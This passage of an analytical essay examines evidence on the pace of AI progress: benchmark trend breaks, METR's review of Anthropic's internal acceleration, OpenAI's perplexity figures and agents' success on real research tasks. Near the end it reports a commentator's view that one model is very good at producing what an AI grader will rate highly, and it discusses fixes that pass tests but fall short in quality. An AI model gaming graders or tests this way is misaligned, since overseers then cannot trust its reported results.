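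Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these leaps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the scorer accepts only a perfect answer, the score is $p^{10}$:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a perfect answer |
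|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column rises gradually while the second stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and his coauthors gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the sharp transitions became smooth curves.

This is a good reason to distrust leaps in all-or-nothing scores as a measure of the pace of progress, but the leaps still matter in practice. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit answer has no use for a model that gets nine digits right. The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. If a task needs 100 correct steps, a model that completes each step with probability 99% finishes the task 37% of the time, and raising that probability to 99.9% raises the completion rate to 90%.

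### Reasoning models

Some jumps remain even on a well-behaved scale, and the clearest came with the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting models that don't use long chains of reasoning and another to those that do. The first line rises 6 points a year and the second rises 14. The second line starts 4.7 points above the first, or about nine months of progress at the older rate.

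A new training method would produce both parts of this change. A developer can apply the method to a model it has already pretrained, so the first gain arrives all at once. The developer can then spend more on the method, and spending that starts small can grow very quickly.

That kind of growth has a limit. If spending on reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a developer's training budget and grows tenfold a year while the whole budget triples, it will take up the entire budget in just under four years. After that, it can grow only as fast as the budget. A steeper slope after a new method is therefore real acceleration, but it may be temporary. The ECI data so far don't show the slope flattening.

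The division between the two lines is also less clean than their labels suggest. Epoch AI points out that developers began to use more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and visible reasoning within the same few months, so we can't tell from the trend which of these changes had the most effect.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The next apparent jump came from a single developer, Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Todd calculated that the model represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's version of the index, an apparent speed-up of 3x. If the model is dated a month later, to allow for the time a full release would have taken, the gain took three months and the apparent speed-up falls to 2x.

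Measured against all developers' models, the jump is much smaller. Outside estimates that converted Anthropic's figures to the public ECI scale put Mythos Preview at about 161, and Todd had heard that even this was slightly high. That is 6 points above Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below Epoch AI's trend line when it came out, and the line rose by 2.4 points over the next two months. Mythos Preview was therefore only about 1.5 points above the line, or roughly five weeks of ordinary progress, so on this scale Anthropic mostly caught up with OpenAI.

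Catching up doesn't explain why Anthropic moved so quickly, and there are several competing explanations:

- Mythos Preview may be an unusually large model. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd takes as a sign that it was about five times the size. Anthropic could not repeat such an increase every few months.
- Models may have begun to learn general skills of planning and correcting their own errors. Someone who can manage a project of several weeks may need little extra skill to manage one of several months, so time horizons would keep growing faster.
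- AI may have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd doubts this, because he estimates that AI assistance was speeding up overall progress by only about 1.2x. Anthropic itself attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it withheld the details.
- Anthropic may have tuned the model to the kinds of tasks in its own index. Its version probably contains more programming and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, while the public ECI depends more on mathematics at the high end.

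The last point would matter even if nobody tuned anything, because recent models are stronger in some areas than in others. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks and 164 on one of software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 on software engineering and 164 overall. The six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate, so giving more weight to software or to mathematics can change both which model leads an index and how fast progress appears.

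Two pieces of later evidence favour the explanation that the jump came from a larger model rather than a better method. First, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after it announced Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7 fell on the company's old trend. If a better method had produced the jump, one might expect Opus 4.7 to share some of the gain, although Anthropic could have finished training it before developing the method. Second, scores on the public index returned to Epoch AI's trend. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the trend in April, and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it in June. No model set a record in July or August, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September was within a few tenths of a point of the extrapolated trend.

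The jump on METR's tasks was real but smaller than predicted. Todd had expected an 80% time horizon of about 6 hours, compared with 1 hour for Opus 4.6, and the early version that METR tested reached about 4 hours. A lasting change also remains possible at Anthropic, where METR later found that the pace had doubled on the company's own index. Globaia, a site that summarises METR's assessment, attributes the gap between METR's figure and Anthropic's lower one mainly to newer, unreleased models, which no public table includes.

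### The same points on four curves

A jump matters for forecasts mainly if it changes the shape of the trend, and curves of many shapes can fit a few data points. The table shows four simple curves fitted to four estimates of the 50% time horizon: 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

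The exponential doubles every 4.75 months throughout. The logistic starts out much the same but levels off at an assumed ceiling of 160 hours, a month of full-time work. The kinked exponential doubles every 6.4 months until o1 and every 3.3 months after it. In the faster-than-exponential curve, the logarithm of the horizon is a quadratic function of time.

| Curve | GPT-4 | o1 | GPT-5 | Opus 4.6 | November 2026 | February 2028 |
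|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 4 min | 40 min | 214 min | 12 h | | |
| Logistic | 3.2 min | 71 min | 218 min | 8.5 h | 29 h | 105 h |
| Exponential | 3.2 min | 70 min | 214 min | 8.5 h | 33 h | 280 h |
| Kinked exponential | 4 min | 40 min | 202 min | 12 h | 84 h | 1,900 h |
| Faster than exponential | 4 min | 40 min | 177 min | 12 h | 157 h | 27,000 h |

The exponential and logistic curves have the largest misses, for o1 and Opus 4.6. Both misses are within the measurement error, since METR's interval for o1, which Epoch AI reproduces, ran from 18 to 84 minutes, and its interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. For February 2028, two years after the last data point, the curves' forecasts range from less than three weeks of work to more than 13 years.

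Nine months after the last point, the logistic and the exponential are still only 4 hours apart. The four points don't determine the ceiling either, since a logistic with a ceiling of 40 hours fits them about as well and gives 37 hours for February 2028. Each new record rules out the lowest ceilings but gives no information about the higher ones. The curves differ mainly above 16 hours, where METR says its older task suite is unreliable, so telling them apart depends on newer and longer tasks. METR's November estimate, which uses such tasks, is a doubling every 3.6 months, closer to the kinked curve than to the slower exponential.

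A better way to choose between curves is to test them on data that wasn't used to fit them. Epoch AI fitted each of its eight curves to the early part of a series, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Across the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. But for any single measure, several curves that bend upward did about as well, and the analysis did not establish a single growth rate.

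That test is limited as a guide to long forecasts. All eight curves rise at a constant or increasing rate, so the analysis didn't test whether a curve that levels off would predict better. Good predictions over six months also don't show which curve will hold for two years, because the fitted curves above differ little over short periods.

### What it takes to detect a break

Someone who picks the date of a break in a trend after looking at the data can make the acceleration look much larger. In Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview, the trend speeds up 1.9-fold if the break is at Claude Opus 4.5. If the break is one model later, at Opus 4.6, it speeds up 4.3-fold, because the new slope then depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

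Epoch AI's analysis of models from December 2021 to December 2025 is a more careful attempt. It used the 17 models that set a record on the ECI and compared a single straight line with two lines that meet at a break, choosing the break date with the smallest errors from 5,000 candidates. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analysis used criteria that penalise extra parameters. The two lines were 13.5 times as well supported as the single line under AIC, and 5.7 times under the stricter BIC. Their slope was about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after it.

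To see how much this depended on particular models, the institute randomly resampled the data 2,000 times. The two-line fit scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. The size of the speed-up was much less certain, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 3.1x.

The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. The date may be this early because the two lines were required to meet. Lines that meet can't represent a sudden step, so the closest fit to a step in September starts the steeper line earlier. The later analysis allowed a step and found one. Epoch AI acknowledges that the earlier analysis also didn't compare the break with a smooth upward bend, so it can't show whether progress changed at a particular time or had been speeding up all along.

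Detecting a new break also takes time. Epoch AI extends its current trend with a band that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time. If the pace had doubled on 9 June 2026, the date of the last model in the fit, the frontier would not leave the band until around 12 November, five months later. If the pace had risen by 25% instead, the frontier would still be well inside the band on 1 January 2027. A single surprising release, or even three months of strong results, therefore can't establish that the trend has changed, and a moderate acceleration could go on for most of a year before it was clear in the public index.

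### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden jumps in the history of nearly forty technological trends. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. It found ten events that had a clear enough trend before them and were worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. Another 53 events were smaller or less certain. The first nuclear weapons were the most extreme case, worth thousands of years of earlier progress in explosive power per kilogram. The SS Great Eastern, an 1858 ship far larger than any before it, was also worth more than a century of earlier progress in ship size.

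There were ten such events across trends that often span a century or more, so a huge jump is rare in any one year. The true rate is probably even lower, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that people already suspected of having jumped.

By the same measure, the jumps in AI are small. When o1 came out in December 2024, it was 8.4 ECI points above the trend of the non-reasoning models, or about 16 months ahead of that trend. AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress, a threshold that suits slow-moving technologies better than AI. At 14 points a year, ten years of progress would be 140 points, more than the 108 points between the weakest and strongest models in Epoch AI's table. A jump worth one year would fall far below the threshold, but at five points per doubling of the time horizon, it would make the horizon about seven times as long.

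## Measurements taken inside AI developers

Developers can see a change in their own pace before anyone else, because they have scores for models they haven't released. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to look for such a change, and METR published its findings on 5 November.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for internal models, training compute by domain, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's list of these data, writes that METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small number of items. Partway through, Anthropic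 also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

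### The slope of Anthropic's index

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The series includes Anthropic's three new internal models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that they raise the estimate from the 1.7x in Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5.

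The confidence interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x under other analysis choices, although 80,000 Hours podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says almost every version still came out around 2x. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. Most of the METR staff on the project share this view, though some disagreement remains, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary.

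The same summary lists ways the estimate could be wrong. It may be too high because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. If a normal rate would have been 25% higher, the recent slope would be a speed-up of 1.5x instead of 1.9x. The estimate could also be too low, since some growth rates inside Anthropic may have risen again recently and an average over the whole year would partly hide that.

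Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so small scoring errors matter more. On the logistic curve behind the ECI, going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%. One faulty question in a hundred can therefore shift a model's position on a nearly saturated benchmark as much as a large real gain would.

Finally, the index concentrates on verifiable tasks, and Naam's figures for real research tasks at OpenAI are a reason to take that limitation seriously. In mathematics, scores may instead understate progress. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that improvement in AI's maths scores has not sped up much, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

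### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic trains with more compute than it used to, but growth in compute was already part of the earlier trend, so compute would have had to grow faster than before to explain the speed-up.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. If the true speed-up is only 1.3x, AI has added about a quarter of the old pace.

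Some of the evidence for this guess is public. The slope changed around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their areas, and one said people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". They described Claude mainly as an assistant. It doesn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though some reported "signs of life".

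The timing is weak evidence because it comes from one change of slope at one company, with nothing to compare it to. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but METR doubts that any of them can account for how long it has lasted.

METR also looked for obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no sign of a significant bottleneck. It is not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding changed several times as it received more detail. A small team working for three months could easily miss a constraint that has not yet started to slow progress.

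### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. The removed material includes most of METR's best evidence and covers important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

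A reader can therefore examine the AECI trend but can't check why METR ruled out compute, how it arrived at 80%, or what it knew about bottlenecks. The public version also doesn't break down the acceleration by stage of training. These omissions make the report hard to dispute. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, so an objection to the scores doesn't address the unpublished part of the case.

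The redacted evidence may not be decisive either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it into a single account.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

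### Twelve times as productive

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and speeding up one person's work doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company's work by the same amount. A researcher who writes code ten times as fast may still spend the afternoon waiting for an experiment to finish.

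The question is ambiguous. Suppose a researcher asks Claude for 20 charts that would have taken 20 hours to make by hand. Without Claude, the researcher would have made the two most useful charts and skipped the rest. The gain is very large if measured by hours saved, but it may be small if measured by what the researcher learned. The averaging method also matters. If nine people say 3x and one says 93x, the mean is 12x but the median is 3x.

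Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised similar problems when Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it mainly asks for basic information, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent answering it. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) criticised another staff survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

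Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that standard economic assumptions still imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. His conclusion holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

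### Anthropic's line at a factor of two

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity within its AI development. The difference between a 1.9x and a 2.1x speed-up therefore has practical consequences, but nobody can measure the speed-up that precisely.

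In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. It was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two.

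METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97x. "Less than two" was accurate, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

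Part of the difficulty is that a "factor of two" can refer to two different comparisons. METR's headline figure compares Anthropic's current pace with its pace before October 2025. The August statement, as Benzinga reports it, compares the pace of research with what it would be without AI. If the pace has doubled and would be 1.2 times the old one without the added AI help, that help multiplies it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. AI's full contribution is somewhat higher, because Claude was already helping a little before October 2025. On METR's central numbers, Anthropic could therefore have doubled its pace while AI's full contribution was still slightly below a factor of two.

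Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in the latest filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed the line set by its policy. Anthropic based this on its current pace and on what it expects from its next models, but the measurement itself remains unsettled. McCandlish had also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of the pace and of where the company stands relative to the policy.

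### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so part of the increase could come from how the models rate it.

Even an accurate share would not measure pace. If Claude's 26% took no staff time and people did the other 74% at the same speed as before, the same staff could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. To double their output, they would also have to do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast. This fits METR's interviews, in which staff attributed most of the speed-up to AI assistance with work that people still lead.

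The index is more useful as an early sign of change. It rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so the division of labour inside Anthropic in early 2027 could differ greatly from the one METR observed.

### OpenAI's record of perplexity

OpenAI has published a different kind of series of internal measurements. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should track how well their models predict text after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. He reasons that later methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced.

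Log-perplexity is another name for the loss:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the test text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the value of this formula. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as it would be between two equally likely tokens.

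OpenAI measures this on a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table lists the log-perplexities and abilities given in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. It also lists the perplexities and geometric mean probabilities they imply, assuming the log-perplexities use natural logarithms and are averaged over tokens.

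| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Productive chains of reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
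| 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

The series shows a steep acceleration in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply. OpenAI attributes the fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. This account differs from METR's 80% figure for Anthropic, but it covers only pretraining at another company, so both could be right.

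Between June 2024 and December 2025, the best ECI score rose by 25 points, while the perplexity of OpenAI's base models hardly improved. Most of OpenAI's gains in that period must have come from reasoning, reinforcement learning and inference compute, which perplexity does not capture.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much it leaves out, using reasoning models whose parameters are public. Among models with the same base perplexity, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other pretraining data. He isn't sure the result holds for closed models such as OpenAI's.

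A fall in loss also doesn't translate directly into a growth rate, because the scaling law has a floor and nobody knows exactly where it is for this test. With an exponent of 0.05, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 115 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.2, and about 9,000 times if it is 0.5. Comparisons between companies are even harder, because each divides text into tokens in its own way and trains on different data.

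The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, worries that the sharp fall may come partly from how it was measured. The choice of test text is one possible source of error. If newer models train on more code that resembles OpenAI's own, they will predict that code better without improving as much elsewhere.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

In Ord's alternative reading of the AECI trend, Mythos's much larger training run brought a one-off jump, as such runs typically do, and allowing for this reduces the speed-up to about 1.4x. A rough calculation gives the same number. Todd estimates that Mythos Preview represented six months of progress in two, which put it four months ahead of the old trend. It was released about halfway through METR's year. If the models are evenly spaced, a four-month jump at that point raises the slope of the best-fitting line by 1.5 × 4/12 = 0.5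 times the old rate. Subtracting this from 1.9 leaves 1.4.

METR's finding about compute does not fully exclude this, because compute can grow at a steady average rate even if most of a year's increase comes in one model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus tier.

The unreleased models provide a partial test of whether Mythos was a single jump. If Anthropic had returned to its old slope after Mythos, adding those models should have lowered the estimate slightly, but it rose from 1.7x to 1.9x. This suggests that a single jump doesn't fully explain the steeper slope, unless the newer models also came from unusually large runs.

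Anthropic may also have been catching up with the frontier. Suppose that its models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 while the frontier gained 14. At 19 points a year, Anthropic would have nearly doubled its own pace but would be only about 1.4 times as fast as the frontier used to be. The 10 and 19 are invented, but METR did find a speed-up of only 1.4x when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how fast it could have moved, or that rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite concern, that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its own internal tests.

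The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but according to Rodriguez the check convinced him. Still, the public frontier remained close to its earlier trend as late as September 2026. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models can argue for a jump at Mythos and no other change.

Longer release delays could reconcile that record with METR's. If a developer used to release models one month after training and now waits four, the public sees only nine months of internal progress over the year in which the delay lengthens. A doubling of the internal pace would then look like a 1.5x speed-up. Anthropic's three unreleased models fit this explanation, but there are no comparable public records of when other developers finish training.

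The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that spending and other inputs explain much of the rise. METR's exclusion of training compute leaves this possible, because Anthropic could have sped up its spending on experiments, staff or training data. Todd estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing about 10x a year in the spring of 2026, against 3x to 4x for OpenAI, so it had more money to spend. But 10x was also Anthropic's longer-term rate, and inputs that keep growing at the same rate would normally produce a steady pace on the index. The argument therefore holds only if inputs began to grow faster around October 2025.

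It also overlaps with METR's explanation. If Anthropic spends ten times as much on running Claude as a research assistant, an economist can count the money as a larger input, while METR counts the result as acceleration due to AI. The two accounts differ in what they predict if the budget stops growing, because better models would still get more research out of each dollar spent on AI labour, whereas a speed-up that came purely from spending would fade.

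Each explanation predicts something that better data could test:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | The largest gains come in the stages of research where staff rely on AI most | Progress and AI use for each stage |
| One very large training run | A step at Mythos, then the old slope | Training compute for every model |
| Catching up | Anthropic slows down once it leads | Unreleased models from all developers on the same tests, dated by when training ended |
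| Faster-growing inputs | The pace follows staff, experiments and spending | Quarterly records of each input since 2023 |
| Tuning to the index | The AECI rises faster than outside tests | Scores on tests that Anthropic has never seen |

METR saw Anthropic's training compute and headcount, so it could run parts of these tests that readers cannot. Testing whether Anthropic merely caught up would take similar access to OpenAI and Google.

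## Benchmark scores against real work

METR's finding about Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, but researchers spend much of their time on poorly specified work. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often AI agents complete the tasks their own staff give them. These success rates are much lower than benchmark results suggest. For the pace of progress, it matters more whether they are also rising more slowly than benchmark scores.

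### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) compares how often agents succeeded without help in March and October. On tasks that OpenAI estimates would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The odds of success grew by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones.

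Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with rates from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rows include both broad categories and specific jobs.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
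|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs finished models) | 25% |

A project usually needs several of these tasks. If the steps are independent, an agent working without help would manage to build an environment, launch a training run and write serving code about 2.5% of the time (0.29 × 0.35 × 0.25). So people can remain central to the research even though agents finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

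In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This sounds far more capable than a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day because OpenAI is describing what the system can do with direction, while the 35% measures how often it succeeds without any.

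### How OpenAI estimates success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains how the company measured task success from January to July. An "agentic classifier", itself an AI system, judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could put the published success rate well above or below the true one. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have uncertain outcomes and agents succeed on 35 of the other 70. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The uncertain tasks are probably also the hardest to check, so even this record of real work may overrepresent tasks that are easy to verify.

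The September rates also include successes that needed human help. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents succeeded on 60% of such tasks, they would have finished fewer than 30% without help. The November edition reports unaided success and uses an updated method, so we can't combine the two editions' rates into one series.

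According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI also warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. These changes could bias the trend in either direction. As models improve, staff may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Staff may also learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of them, which would exaggerate it.

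There is some evidence for both. OpenAI says that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Between January and August, agents' output also grew notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table. If the models stayed the same but monitoring rose from 50% to 80% of tasks, with serving code making up the rest, the average success rate would rise from 52% to 68%.

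### Naam's sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam converts these records into time horizons. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Google's chart, published with the release of Gemini Argon, covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

Naam has already adjusted the OpenAI figure upward, because some failures come from ambiguous or impossible requests and from faulty tools. He compares both figures with the horizons implied by the models' ECI scores, counting every five points as a doubling of the horizon. The benchmark-based estimate is about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long.

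The nine-hour figure comes from a conversion rather than a direct measurement. The longest 80% horizon METR found on its older tasks was about 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. This 4-hour horizon is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, although it is for an older model from another company.

The two sides may also measure human time differently. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam mentions estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimated times assume someone who already knows its systems, this difference accounts for up to a factor of ten in the gap. With the full factor of ten removed, the remaining gap would be 3.3x, or about six months of progress at METR's 3.6-month doubling time.

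Even at face value, 33x is only about five doublings ($\log_2 33 = 5.04$), or 18 months at that rate. METR's earlier results give almost the same lag. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (2025) lists 20 minutes as the best 80% horizon before GPT-5, reached by both o3 and Claude Opus 4. Those models came out in spring 2025, about a year and a half before October 2026.

Naam's argument about current capabilities is therefore fairly strong, and OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. An agent with a nine-hour horizon will fail most of the time when given a day of research. But if the gap stays this size, performance on real work would trail the benchmark forecasts by only a year or two.

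### Why agents fail at work they seem able to do

Real tasks often lack a clear goal. Lee points out that they depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal can change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. Benchmark designers have to settle all of this in advance so that a program can score the answer.

More intelligence doesn't automatically solve this problem. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. That is one commentator's impression, but if he is right, OpenAI's success rates are also less reliable, because an AI classifier produces them.

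Agents also often lack context that employees have, such as which shortcuts the team tolerates, why last month's experiment failed and whom to ask about a strange error. Much of this is never written down, so an agent has to guess or work without it.

Automatic tests miss some aspects of quality too. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, gives models real bugs from open-source projects and accepts any fix that passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked project maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the code, to review AI-written fixes that had passed. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents couldn't revise their work in response to feedback, as a human contributor would, so the result probably understates what they could do in normal use.

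Hidden defects reduce an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of the solutions that pass the tests are unacceptable for other reasons. A model then has to pass the tests 94% of the time to produce acceptable work 80% of the time. Given the slope of Claude Opus 4.5's curve, this would make the model's 80% horizon about 11 times shorter but its 50% horizon only 1.8 times shorter. If half the passing solutions were unacceptable at every task length, the model could never reach 80%, however high its test scores. A modest defect rate combined with a demanding threshold may therefore explain part of Naam's large gap.

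Errors also do more harm in real work than on METR's tasks, few of which penalize mistakes, as Witkin pointed out. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of finishing a three-hour job, and checking its work takes half an hour. On average, delegating the job saves about 50 minutes. If each failure also takes two hours to repair, delegating loses about 12 minutes. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's staff report that seemingly finished assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human work to correct.

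### Tasks that need judgment

METR has started to test some of these weaknesses directly. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers judgment as well as long coding tasks. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments.

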